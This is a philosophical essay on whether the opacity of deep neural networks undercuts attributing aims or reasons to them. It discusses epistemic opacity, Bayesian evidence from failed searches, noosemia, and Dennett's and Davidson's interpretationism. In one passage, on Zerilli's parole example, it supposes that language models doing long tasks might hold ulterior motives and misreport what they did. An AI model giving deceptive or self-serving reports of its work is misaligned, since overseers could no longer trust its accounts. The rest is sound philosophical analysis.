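# Does the opacity of deep networks undermine claims about what they are trying to do?

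## What is opaque about a deep network, and what it means to say it is trying to do something

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. Such networks recognise faces, play chess and, as large language models, generate chatbots' text. People often describe them as having purposes, saying that a chess program is trying to win or that a chatbot wants to please. People also call them black boxes, because nobody can yet fully explain how a large network arrives at its output. Some writers conclude from this opacity that claims about a network's goals are meaningless or at least unjustified, while others reply that a system may have reasons that nobody knows.

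A deep network is in one respect very easy to inspect, because anyone who has the file containing its numbers can read each of them and repeat every multiplication. McNeill (2022), in the recorded conference talk *AI3SD Video*, found it puzzling that designers who know the data, the training method and everything that happens inside their systems still call them uninterpretable.

### From weights to behaviour

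The basic unit of a network is the neuron, named by loose analogy with brain cells. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A neuron with inputs x₁ to xₙ therefore outputs σ(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ is often the rule "replace negative numbers with zero". With this rule, if a neuron has inputs 3 and 2, weights 0.5 and −0.4, and a bias of 0.1, the sum is 1.5 − 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.8, and the neuron passes 0.8 to the next layer. If the second input rises from 2 to 5, the sum falls to −0.4 and the neuron outputs zero. After training, the weights normally stay the same from one input to the next, while the numbers the neurons compute, called activations, change with every input.

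Nobody picks the weights by hand. Engineers choose the architecture, meaning the number of neurons and their arrangement, and leave the rest to training, which Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe for the simple case of labelled examples. The network starts with arbitrary weights. It receives a picture of an animal and outputs a guess at the animal's name, and a loss function turns the error into a number, for instance the square of the difference between the guess and the right answer. An algorithm called gradient descent then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight the other way or the same way accordingly:

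w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The algorithm repeats this update over the training data until the loss is low, and the engineers then test the network on examples they held back. For a language model, the "label" is the next piece of the text. Developers usually add a later stage of training that rewards the kinds of answers they prefer.

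All of this is well understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first machine-learning course often write their own version of backpropagation, the method for calculating those gradients. The trained network is harder to understand. An ordinary programmer might name a variable "last_character_typed", which tells a colleague what the variable is for. *Deep Learning* (2018) contrasts this with a network, whose developers can identify one of its numbers only by location, as the value of a certain node in a certain layer. Labelling individual weights would not help much either. The philosopher Carlos Zednik points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) that networks often learn abstract features of their data that do not map neatly onto single weights.

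So we can at least begin to answer McNeill's puzzle. A network can be, in the words of *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), "fully transparent" as a piece of mathematics and still "largely semantically unintelligible". We have the whole formula, but generally nothing tells us what its parts mean in terms of animals, chess or whatever else the network deals with. Interpretability research tries to supply those meanings by examining the internals of networks to explain what they do.

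### Opaque to whom, and when

The most widely cited definition of opacity comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who was writing about computer simulations before the current boom in deep learning. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a knower X at a time t if and only if X does not know, at t, all the epistemically relevant elements of the process. The process is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all.

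Both definitions relate a process to a knower, and the plain version also names a time. A network's opacity is therefore relative, much as a book's difficulty depends on its reader. A network may be opaque to its users and less so to its engineers, or opaque to everyone this year and to fewer people in ten years. In *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, Greif identifies this relativity at two levels. Individuals differ in what they know and need to know about a system, and kinds of mind differ in how much information they can take in. On this reading, even essential opacity depends on both the process and the limits of the mind trying to understand it. Humphreys himself considered forms of science that machines could follow and humans could not.

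*Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (2023) treats opacity as a barrier to knowledge or understanding that is partly objective, in that a deep network is more opaque than a set of hand-written rules regardless of who examines them.

Because the definition includes the word "all," one unknown relevant step is enough to make a process opaque, even to someone who knows a great deal about it. Humphreys noted that readers could define partial and full opacity if they wanted to. Which steps are relevant depends on the person and on what they are trying to establish. In Humphreys's example, one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, argue that astronomers can establish the reliability of an opaque image-reconstruction method without examining its inner workings, as long as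 other methods provide independent checks. The steps that matter to whether an image is accurate may differ from those that explain why the algorithm produced it, and both may differ from the steps that matter to what a system is aiming at.

Deep networks may be opaque only for now, or they may be essentially opaque. Humphreys held that most simulations calculate too quickly and intricately for any person or team to retrace or grasp the steps in practice, and the same is true of a large network's arithmetic. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, calls opacity "standard" when a system's analysts do not know how it works, "deep" when they cannot know, and "shallow" when it affects only the people whom the system makes decisions about. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) are more hopeful. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they hypothesize that networks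 contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg as saying that a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water would yield only a mountain of tape, in which nobody could find the turbulence or the temperature. But physicists use the concept of temperature to explain a good deal about water while ignoring nearly everything on the tape. Whether similar concepts could explain what a network does is an empirical question that the number of multiplications does not settle.

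### Secrecy, inexperience and size

In *How the machine thinks* (2016), Burrell distinguished opacity due to corporate or state secrecy, opacity due to technical illiteracy, and opacity that arises from the scale and character of machine-learning algorithms themselves. COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, illustrates the first kind. Its owner keeps the workings private, but Doboszewski and Elder report that the documentation indicates the program is not too complex to understand. Disclosure would remove this kind of opacity, as a course in statistics would remove the second. A commercial chatbot is opaque to most of its users in all three ways, which makes it easy to mistake a company's refusal to explain its system for proof that nobody understands it. Only the opacity that remains for an expert with full access bears on whether a network's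 aims can be known.

In 2023, Anders Søgaard of the University of Copenhagen divided that remaining opacity into two kinds. Doboszewski and Elder discuss this division, as do Stein and Raidl. A network is *inference-opaque* when experts cannot, on inspection, say why in general it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot say how its training data produced its weights. Similarly, a doctor can give two different explanations of a cancer diagnosis, one by pointing to a patch on the X-ray and the other by citing past patients with the same symptoms.

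Søgaard then considered five properties that might make networks opaque: they are big, they compute with continuous quantities, they are nonlinear (the output need not change in proportion to the input), they rely on internal variables with no assigned meaning, and they learn from small batches of data in sequence. The test was to add one of these properties to a model that is easy to follow and see whether it becomes opaque. A small decision tree, which is a chain of if-then questions, is already nonlinear, and people follow it easily, so nonlinearity alone does not cause opacity. Nobody can follow a tree with a million nested questions, so Søgaard concluded that size is sufficient for inference-opacity. Training-opacity comes from learning in sequence when the order of the examples affects the result. Even a network with two weights is training-opaque if it learned from thousands of examples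 in a random order that nobody recorded. Søgaard found no small model that was inference-opaque but admitted to having no proof that size is the only cause.

If that explanation is right, any sufficiently large model would share neural networks' inference-opacity. So would people, as Søgaard argued. A doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea have all, by chance, had bushy eyebrows may diagnose it in the next patient with bushy eyebrows without knowing whether the eyebrows influenced her. Nobody can print out the computations in her head, whereas anyone with a network's file can print out its computations. Søgaard therefore judged networks less opaque than humans in practice. This comparison concerns our access to the two processes and leaves open whether the network's process amounts to having reasons.

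It is less clear how opaque training is. Søgaard thought that someone with the complete training history could, at least in principle, find out what led a network to its final weights. Stein and Raidl doubt that access is enough, though they are concerned with something broader, the whole course of the weights during learning. Designers with full access still struggle to explain grokking, in which a network that seems only to have memorised its training examples abruptly starts, much later, to handle new ones. Stein and Raidl attribute the difficulty to features that training shares with complex natural systems, including a sensitivity to starting conditions like that of a ball balanced on the ridge of a roof. Some of the opacity may be permanent, because training without those features would be a different way of learning.

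Greif observes that there is no agreed definition of opacity, and *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks* (Raleigh and Knoks 2025) is devoted to clarifying the concept. Inference-opacity matters more for claims about what a network is trying to do, since those claims concern the network as it now runs. Training-opacity matters indirectly, because a system's history is often a clue to its aims.

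### What "it is trying to win" claims

When we say that a chess program is trying to win, we credit it with an aim, meaning a state of affairs that its behaviour is organised to bring about. (Other writers say goal, objective or desire.) This claim is about more than the program's record, since a weak program may try to win and lose every game, and a coin that lands heads ten times in a row has not tried to land heads. The claim is partly about how the program would play in games it has not played. If it is trying to win, and is competent enough to see the danger, it will decline a free queen when taking it would allow checkmate, and it will look for another line of attack when its opponent closes one off. A system has agency if it acts on its aims in the light of information about the world, which here is the position of the pieces.

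The claim is also not about what the program's makers want. Engineers want low loss and adjust the weights until they get it, but that doesn't mean the finished network itself aims at low loss, at winning, or at anything at all.

When we say what something is trying to do, we often also talk about its reasons, and "reason" has two senses that are easy to confuse. Suppose Anna takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly thinks it will rain. The umbrella belongs to a colleague who needs it back today, but Anna has forgotten this. Her *motivating* reason, the consideration she acted on, was the rain. The *normative* reason, the consideration that really counted in favour of taking the umbrella, was her colleague's need, which played no part in what she did. A strong chess player can often find the normative reason for a program's move by studying the board, for example that the knight now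 attacks king and queen together. But the player can't tell from the board whether the program acted on that fact.

Disputes about what a network is "really" doing tend to mix up three questions: whether the system has any aim at all, which aim it has, and by what mechanism it pursues that aim. A program that seems to be trying to win might instead aim to capture pieces. Since captures usually help to win games, the difference may show only in the rare position that calls for a sacrifice. Two programs that are both trying to win might also use different mechanisms, one working through future moves and the other responding to patterns on the board without looking ahead.

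Someone who cannot explain why a network gives its outputs has at best a partial answer to the question of mechanism. Whether this also limits their answers to the other two questions depends on what a system needs in order to have an aim, and theories of belief and desire differ on whether it needs a particular kind of inner mechanism.

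## The argument from opacity to no agency

Several arguments against attributing aims to deep networks start from their opacity, and people often mix them up. Some sceptics deny that a network has any aims, while others deny only that anyone is in a position to say it does. One psychological argument is that people see aims in a network because they cannot see its workings. A philosophical argument is that a network's internal states are the wrong kind of thing to be reasons. An objection that defeats one of these arguments may not defeat the others.

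### No reasons found, so no reasons

The simplest version goes like this:

1. Nobody can find the reasons for which a deep network produces its outputs.
2. If nobody can find a system's reasons, the system has none.
3. A system that has no reasons for what it does has no aims.
4. Therefore deep networks have no aims.

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) lists explanatory reasons alongside normative and motivating ones, and borrows an example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez. John punches Peter because Peter has betrayed him. John's knowledge of the betrayal explains the punch, but his motivating reason is the betrayal itself. Nobody doubts that a network's outputs have explanations, so the argument must be using "reason" to mean a motivating reason.

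Let us grant the first premise for now and consider the second. Suppose a company runs a chess program on its own server and keeps the source code in an encrypted file. You play against the program online. It defends its king, gives up a bishop to open a line of attack, and beats you. Without the key to the file, neither you nor anyone else can say how it chose any of its moves. Then the company sends you the key, and you read in the code that the program lists its legal moves, follows the possible replies several moves deep, scores the resulting positions by how good they are for its own side, and plays the move that leads to the best score.

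You now know much more than you did, but the program on the server has not changed. It would have played the same moves if the key had stayed in a safe. If it is trying to win now, it was trying to win before. According to the second premise, however, it acquired its aim when the key reached you. The company's engineers also had the key all along, so the program would have had an aim relative to them but not relative to you. Opacity can vary in this way because Humphreys defined it relative to a knower and a time, but what the program's behaviour is organised to bring about doesn't depend on who has read the file.

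The chess program would still have its aim if nobody could read it. This answers a defender who says that somebody could always read the program, whereas nobody can read a large network. Suppose the engineers die and the only copy of the decryption key burns, or the decrypted code is too long for any human to follow in a lifetime. The program would go on playing as before, and there is no point at which its aim could have disappeared.

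The example shows only that the second premise is false, and that nobody being able to find something doesn't mean it isn't there unless we know more about the search. It does not show that deep networks have aims. The file might have contained a routine that picks legal moves at random and got very lucky. The example also doesn't depend on any particular theory of aims. Someone who follows Daniel Dennett's intentional stance credits the program with a desire to win because this predicts its play. They make that prediction from the board, which was visible before the key arrived.

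### When a failed search counts

The argument is more reasonable if it treats a failure to find aims as evidence against them rather than proof. Failed searches are often good evidence. A vet who X-rays a dog and sees no swallowed coin can be fairly sure there is no coin, because coins show up on X-rays. The vet would have learned very little from feeling the dog's belly and noticing nothing.

Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. Let p be the probability, before the search, that a network has a certain aim. Let d be the chance that the search detects the aim if the network has it, which statisticians call the power of the search, and let f be the chance that it reports the aim in a network that lacks it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the network has the aim is

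P(aim | nothing found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose the odds are even, so p is 0.5, and the search never raises a false alarm. Picture 200 networks, 100 of which have the aim. A search with a power of 20% finds the aim in 20 of those and misses it in 80. It also finds nothing in the 100 networks without the aim. So it finds nothing in 180 networks, and 80 of these, or 44%, have the aim. The failed search has lowered the probability only from 50% to 44%. If the power is 95%, the search misses the aim in just 5 of the 100, so 5 of the 105 networks in which it finds nothing, or about 5%, have the aim.

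Not searching has a power of zero, so someone who hasn't searched should stay at 50%. Much the same goes for someone who has scrolled through a file of weights and seen only numbers. Repeating a weak search helps if the attempts are independent. Five unsuccessful searches with 20% power each would lower the probability from 50% to about 25%. But five teams using the same method will tend to miss the same aims, so the fifth failure may add almost no evidence. False alarms also matter, because if a method reports the aim in 20% of the networks that have it and in 20% of those that don't, a negative result doesn't change the odds.

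This is a problem for the argument from opacity, because the more opaque a network is to our tools, the more likely we are to miss any aims it has, and the less we learn from finding none. A convincing negative result would require tools that usually find aims where they exist, and a network we could search with such tools would not be very opaque in the relevant sense. The 20% and 95% above are only illustrations. How much a real negative result should change our view depends on measured detection rates and on what the researchers were looking for, since a thorough search for the aim of winning could easily miss the aim of capturing pieces.

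### Nobody can check, so nobody may say

A more cautious sceptic makes no claim about what networks lack:

1. Nobody can check whether a deep network has a given aim.
2. Nobody is entitled to attribute an aim that nobody can check.
3. Therefore nobody is entitled to attribute aims to deep networks.

The encrypted chess program is not a counterexample, because the conclusion is about what we may claim, not what the network is like. For the same reason, the conclusion doesn't show that networks lack agency. If we can't check whether a chatbot wants to please its users, we also can't check that it doesn't, so a sceptic who accepts this argument should neither assert nor deny that networks have aims.

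Whether we should accept it depends on what "check" means. If checking an aim means tracing every step from input to output, nobody can check the aims of a large network or a town council. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli imagines a council that bans tall buildings. To explain the ban, it could have its members' brains scanned before the vote, but it would do far better to state the two or three considerations that persuaded the majority. Zerilli classes both brains and deep networks as what the psychologist David Marr called "Type 2" systems, in which a great many processes act at once and no description of their interaction is simpler than the interaction itself. If we needed a full trace before attributing an aim, we couldn't attribute aims to one another. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) make a similar point about trust, noting that doctors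 have relied on paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain.

If checking a claim only means gathering evidence for or against it, the first premise is false, at least for some systems. Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. We assume that it wants to win, rank its 20 or 30 legal moves from best to worst, and expect it to play one of the top few. Its next move could easily show that prediction to be wrong. Claims about which features an opaque network relies on can be tested in the same way. Zerilli recounts how Marco Ribeiro and colleagues examined a network that told photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They used a method called LIME, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one near a single case, and found that the network was relying on snow, without having to understand all the weights. Most of the wolves in the training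 photographs had snow behind them and the huskies did not.

Zerilli's comparison with people suggests that if a short statement of reasons is good enough from a council, it is good enough from a machine. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* objects that people who give a reason tend to hold themselves to it afterwards. A manager who says she hired someone for their experience will feel some pressure to favour experience next time, so asking for her reasons makes her easier to predict. A program that generates explanations of a network puts no such pressure on the network. This is a good reason to be warier of a machine's explanations than of a colleague's. But it does not restore the sceptic's second premise, because the evidence from the snow and the chess moves doesn't depend on anyone keeping their word.

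Such evidence also has limits. Zerilli concedes that we could predict an agent's behavior with high confidence by simulating it and still be no closer to understanding why it acted as it did. Two different aims may also predict the same moves in every game we have seen. So how justified we are in attributing an aim depends on the aim. We may have excellent grounds for saying that a program is trying to do well at chess but hardly any for saying whether it prefers a quick win to a slow one.

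### An illusion that comes from not seeing the mechanism

Some sceptics turn from networks to the people who use them:

1. People attribute aims to networks because they can't see how networks work.
2. An attribution that arises in this way is an illusion.
3. Therefore the aims people see in networks are an illusion.

*Noosemia* (De Santis and Rizzi, 2025) gives the fullest account of the first premise. De Santis and Rizzi coined the title word, from the Greek for "mind" and "sign", for users' tendency to credit a generative AI system with intentions and an inner life because its language is fluent and surprising and its workings are hidden. In one of their examples, De Santis pointed a phone at a fridge behind the counter of a café. The model on the phone named the bottles and identified the place as a bar from the counter's reflection in the glass door. The friend who worked there was astonished.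 De Santis and Rizzi compare such users to the audience of a magic show, who know there is a trick and are enchanted anyway.

This is plausible, but the evidence is thin and mostly anecdotal. De Santis and Rizzi say that they did not set out to measure the effect or derive testable hypotheses. They also list "an excess of opacity", along with repeated errors and loss of surprise, among the things that can make the impression of a mind collapse. If opacity can both produce and destroy that impression, we need to know how much opacity has each effect before we can say that it explains what people believe.

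Perhaps anything that answers us in good sentences will seem to have a mind, whether or not we could look up how it works. Hidden workings may not be the main cause of that impression. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum built ELIZA, a chat program that imitated a psychotherapist with simple rules, inserting the user's words into stock questions or replying "Please go on." *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) recounts that Weizenbaum was astonished when people, including people in the profession, attributed empathy and personality to it.

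The second premise has a different problem. A belief with a bad origin can still be true. A man who believes his neighbours are home only because he dreamed it may still be right. A bad origin can show that his holding the belief is no evidence for it. If users would attribute aims to a chatbot equally often whether it had them or not, then their impressions are like the search above that raised as many false alarms as true ones, and we should ignore them. This conclusion is useful, but it leaves open whether the network has aims, so we need better evidence.

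De Santis and Rizzi describe an "explanatory gap" between what a language model visibly does and the hidden process that produces it. They also warn against confusing a user's experience of a mind with the presence of one, which is a second gap, between how the system seems and how it is. The argument treats the first gap as if it showed that the second exists, but closing the first can also confirm how the system seemed. When we read ELIZA's rules, the apparent empathy disappears, because nothing in the program deals with the user's feelings. When we decrypt the chess program, the aim of winning survives, because the code compares positions by how favourable they are. The user's surprise was of the same sort in both cases, so we could learn which impression was right only by examining the mechanism. De Santis and Rizzi say that noosemia does not imply real intentions in the machine, and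 they allow that the line may blur as systems become more capable.

### The reverse mistake

Opacity also tempts people in the other direction:

1. Nobody knows what goes on inside a deep network.
2. So nobody can rule out that it wants things.
3. So it may well want things.

The first step exaggerates, but the last step contains the more serious mistake, because "may" changes its meaning there. Being unable to rule something out makes it possible, while "may well" suggests that it is fairly likely, which doesn't follow from ignorance. Under Bayes' rule, someone who has learned nothing keeps the probability they started with. The calculation above assumed even odds for convenience, without evidence about networks. Someone with good grounds for starting at 2% should stay at about 2% after hearing that experts can't interpret the weights.

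Before the encrypted file is decrypted, someone who has seen none of the games knows only that it might contain a chess program that tries to win, a payroll system, holiday photographs or something else. The encryption hides all of these equally well, so it is not evidence for any one of them. Similarly, a network's opacity is not evidence that it has one particular aim rather than another. If our ignorance of what is inside were a reason to think that the network may well want to deceive us, it would be an equally good reason to think that it may well want to be honest with us, and these can't both be likely.

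People who reason like this often have in mind the more sensible thought that a small chance of something very bad can justify precautions. That may be right, since we lock doors without believing that a burglar is probably outside. But this is an argument about what to do, and it requires an estimate of how likely and how bad the harm would be. It gives us no grounds for saying that the network wants things.

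### The wrong kind of state

The most philosophical version starts from what it is to act for a reason:

1. To explain an act by the agent's reasons is either to cite the states that caused it or disposed the agent towards it, or to show how the act made sense from the agent's point of view.
2. On the first view, those states must involve treating something as counting in favour of the act, and the states of a black-box model do not.
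3. On the second view, the agent must have concerns and beliefs that we can recognise, and a black-box model has none.
4. Therefore black-box models do not act for reasons.

This argument strengthens a dilemma from Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*. Graff makes a narrower argument against the idea, which Graff finds in Zerilli and in Kevin Baum and colleagues, that explainable AI methods reveal a model's reasons for its classifications. Graff concludes that we should treat the output of these methods as something else, such as causal explanation, and that talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much of the systems and rely on them too heavily.

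In the wolf and husky example, everyone agrees that snow in the photograph led the network to answer "wolf". Zerilli reads this as an inference from a belief. The network believes that snow indicates a wolf, finds snow in the picture, and concludes that the picture shows a wolf. On Graff's first view of reasons, this is more than a figure of speech only if the network takes the snow to be a point in favour of its answer. When Anna took the umbrella, the thought of rain caused her arm to move, but she also took the rain to be a point in favour of carrying an umbrella. A cause can operate without any such attitude, as when snow makes a road slippery. Graff finds it unclear how the causal states of a black-box model could supply this normative attitude.

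On the second view, we try to show the decision in a positive light, as the agent would see it, and we needn't find any particular state inside the agent. To do this, we have to accurately answer questions such as "Why did that seem worth doing?" This is easy with Anna, since we know what it is to dislike getting wet. But we don't know where to begin with the wolf classifier, and nothing suggests that it matters to the network whether the animal is a wolf.

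Zerilli replies that a reason explanation can meet a lower standard. It should let people assess a decision, and for that it is often enough that the explanation has the form of beliefs and desires and predicts what the system will do. Zerilli says that machines do not literally possess beliefs and desires, but that the words are not mere metaphor either, because something in the network plays the role in our interpretation of it that a belief plays in our interpretation of a person. In a network that assigns risk scores to prisoners who are up for parole, inputs such as age and number of earlier arrests serve as beliefs about the prisoner. The patterns the network learned in training serve as general beliefs, for instance that people over 21 who have committed an offence above level 8 on a scale of seriousness are high-risk. If we knew these beliefs, we could predict that the network would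 classify a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender with a level 7 offence as low-risk. A few beliefs can be enough for such predictions. Zerilli cites a finding that the scores of one American risk tool, which used 137 variables, could be predicted from just the offender's age and number of previous convictions.

Zerilli admits that his account works less well for desires than for beliefs. A chess program seeks a win, and a thermostat maintains a temperature when something disturbs it, but the parole network reproduces the kind of response it was trained to give, so its goal comes close to "do what it does". Zerilli considers this goal trivial but good enough, because we need to know the system's function as well as its beliefs to predict its scores. He adds that we can safely ignore ulterior motives, since such systems are too simple to have any. This may be true of a network that produces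 a risk score, but it is not a safe assumption for language models that carry out long tasks and then report on what they did.

Zerilli and Graff both find very little that classifiers want. They disagree about whether a useful, predictive interpretation is enough to attribute reasons to a system. Zerilli argues that it is, based on what people need when they assess decisions. Someone who thinks that a reason has to be something the system itself treats as a reason can accept everything about the parole network and still not be persuaded by Zerilli's argument.

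Two other replies come from Eva Schmidt, Kevin Baum and their co-authors. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) consider a personnel manager, Herbert, whose software ranks an applicant called April last. If Herbert disagrees with the ranking, he needs to know the reasons for it, since he and the software may each have information the other lacks. Otherwise he can't decide responsibly or deserve blame for a bad decision. This is a strong case that people like Herbert need explanations in terms of reasons, but needing them doesn't guarantee that true ones exist. Herbert might also manage with normative reasons, meaning facts about April that count for or against her, whether or not the software acted on them.

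Schmidt, Baum and colleagues reply more directly in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, arguing that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its own practical reasons. They start from the claim that people rely on AI systems because of how well the systems serve them. One could add that a system can hardly keep giving the right answer in new cases unless it is sensitive to whatever makes the answer right, and that answering out of such sensitivity is close to answering for a reason. This has some force against the idea that a network's success is mere coincidence. But a pocket calculator also works extremely well, and few people would say that it has reasons for its sums. Good performance would support talk of reasons only in combination with something else, perhaps flexibility in how the system reaches its result.

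Babic and colleagues take a third approach and stop asking for motivating reasons. When a patient called Tom wants to know why an algorithm put him low in the queue for a kidney, a method such as LIME gives him a simplified model that fits his case but may not fit the next patient's. They call this a rationalisation and argue that Tom deserves a justification in terms of need, likely benefit and fairness. They compare this to an appeal court, which examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and normally doesn't ask what moved the judge. The proposal may well be right for kidney queues, but it doesn't address whether the algorithm has aims. A queue drawn up by tossing a coin might be justifiable in some emergencies, even though a coin has no aims. Babic and colleagues write that the motivating reasons of complex models are "not accessible to us", but this leaves open whether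 the models have such reasons at all.

The second premise, that it is unclear how a network's states could amount to treating something as a reason, is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that we don't yet know enough about those states, in which case this is the argument from failed searches again, and it is only as strong as the search. Or it may mean that states of that kind *could not* amount to treating something as a reason, however well we understood them. The argument then no longer depends on opacity, since it would apply equally to a perfectly transparent network. This second claim is much more interesting, but it needs a theory of what attitudes are made of, and calling the model a black box does not support it.

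The third premise is more convincing for some networks than for others. Graff is writing about models that classify things, and a wolf detector has no recognisable concerns. A program that plays whole games of chess, protects its king and finds new lines of attack when we block the old ones gives us much more to interpret. Its apparent concern for the king may not really be its own, but we can't say in advance that there is nothing to interpret.

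### Objections that don't depend on opacity

We can test whether an objection to AI agency rests on opacity by asking whether it would still stand if somebody fully understood how the network works. Several well-known objections would, so they do not rest on opacity.

Rehak argues that AI systems only implement purposes set by the people who build and deploy them. Even the randomness in ChatGPT's answers is there because developers added it. When a system fails to serve its purpose, its makers adjust it, as they would any other tool. An agent, on this account, has its own intention, an internal representation of its situation, and a moment of conscious decision. The argument does not depend on the system being opaque.

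The objection conflates where an aim came from with who has it. A sheepdog's interest in keeping the flock together comes from breeders and a trainer, but the dog has that interest and acts on it when it runs after a stray sheep. Engineers also don't set a network's aims the way we set a thermostat, since training determines the weights and may produce patterns that nobody planned. Zerilli gives the example of a medical system that might link asthma with recovery from pneumonia, when the likely cause is that hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. If a network can pick up on something its designers never intended, we can't infer its aims from their intentions either.

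Rehak also holds that intention and internal representation are "not present at all" in these systems. This is a claim about what is inside a network, so opacity makes it harder for the sceptic to defend. Anyone who says there is no internal representation of the situation needs to have looked for one with a method that would probably have found it.

Another objection draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that having reasons is part of a social practice. If Alice tells Bob that it will rain, she commits herself to backing this up when he asks how she knows. Some philosophers say that AI systems cannot make such commitments and therefore cannot take part in the practice, however useful their statements are. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's theory to reply that the extreme complexity of deep networks doesn't disqualify them, and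 that a system can take part if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons. The issue is then what the system can do when challenged and whether that is enough for a real commitment, which reading the weights would not obviously settle.

Lastly, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that if we infer agency from behaviour alone, behaviour becomes our definition of agency, and we can no longer tell an agent from a good imitation. They sort systems into three classes by how they process information. The simplest systems pass their input on, perhaps amplified and with some noise: R(t) = α(t)I(t) + ε(t), where I is the input, R the output, α a scaling factor that doesn't depend on the input, and ε random noise. Systems in the second class transform their input more thoroughly,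 but always by the same rule T: R(t) = T[I(t)] + ε(t). In the highest class, the system's own activity changes the rule. Kagan and colleagues propose that agency requires this, though they don't think it is sufficient.

A plain image classifier whose weights are fixed after training seems to fail this condition. Language models are harder to judge. Their weights are usually fixed too, but a model takes the text it has generated so far as input, and this changes how it responds to what comes next. We could describe this as a fixed rule applied to a growing input or as a rule that the system's own activity keeps modifying. The choice depends on where we draw the boundary of the system, and we would have to make it even if we understood every weight.

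## What must be true of a system for it to have aims

Kagan and colleagues tie agency to how a system processes information. Other philosophers tie aims to what a system does, to what it represents internally, or to its history and surroundings. If an aim is a pattern in behaviour, we can look for it without examining the system's internals. Opacity matters more if an aim is an internal state, because behaviour then gives us only indirect evidence of it.

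### Patterns in behaviour

Some people think a person either has a belief or doesn't, as with a virus. Others think having a belief is more like having style, where whether someone has it depends partly on who is asking and why. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, drew on both views. He argued that whether a person has a belief is an objective fact, but that we can discover it only by using a certain strategy to predict the person's behavior and seeing how well it works.

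Dennett called this strategy the intentional stance and compared it with two others. To predict an alarm clock from the *physical stance*, we calculate what its parts will do from their materials and the laws of physics. From the *design stance*, we assume that the clock works as its makers intended and will ring at the time we set, whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the *intentional stance*, we treat a thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively in this way really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is nothing more to having them.

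Dennett's account doesn't grant aims to everything we can describe as having beliefs and desires. We could say that a lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett excluded the lectern because we already knew that it wouldn't move and made up a belief and a desire to fit. With a chess computer, the stance gives us predictions that we often have no other practical way of making.

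A more serious worry is that the stance may be useful only because we are ignorant. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to say that it wants anything. Dennett took an extreme version of this worry from Robert Nozick, who imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict everything we do from our particles. They could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. Dennett replied that if they saw only this, they would miss that countless other movements, by him or someone else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If Dennett is right, the Martians' predictions don't show that the broker doesn't want the shares, and a complete account of a network's arithmetic would not show that the network has no aims.

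In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) counts a pattern in data as real if some description of the data is shorter than a full list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". For a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white, a full list takes 900 bits. But if every row repeats ten black dots and then ten white ones, with some exceptions, we can send that rule and a list of the exceptions instead. Locating one dot among 900 takes about 10 bits, so a picture with 20 exceptions needs only about 200 bits plus a short rule. If the dots are random, no rule makes the description shorter.

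Dennett then imagined a chess computer inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. Someone who knew the rules could work out the grid's future by updating a few trillion cells again and again. If they also realised which groups of cells stood for which chess moves, they could get a good prediction in a moment by working out White's best move. Such a grid is opaque in much the same way as a deep network, but it would be playing chess even before anybody noticed.

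On Dennett's view, whether a system has aims doesn't depend on whether anyone understands its workings. Opacity can still weaken our evidence, because a pattern that has held in every game a system has played may fail in a position we haven't tried, and examining its workings might have revealed this in advance. Dennett also accepted that two interpretations might predict someone's behavior equally well but attribute different desires to her, with no deeper fact to settle which is right.

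### Interpreting Kurt and Karl

Like Dennett, Donald Davidson was an interpretationist. He thought a system has the beliefs and desires that make best sense of its behaviour. He asked how we could understand a stranger from scratch, and called this task radical interpretation. According to Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, the interpreter must first find out which sentences the stranger holds true in which circumstances. We can know that someone holds a sentence true before we know what it means. If Kurt agrees to "Es regnet" when it is raining near him and rejects it when it is dry, we can guess that the sentence means it is raining, then test this against the other things he says and does. We have to assume that Kurt is mostly right about the weather, since otherwise we could learn nothing about his words from his agreement.

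The interpreter doesn't use facts about Kurt's brain. If all the evidence for an attitude is public, hiding a system's inner workings removes none of the interpreter's evidence.

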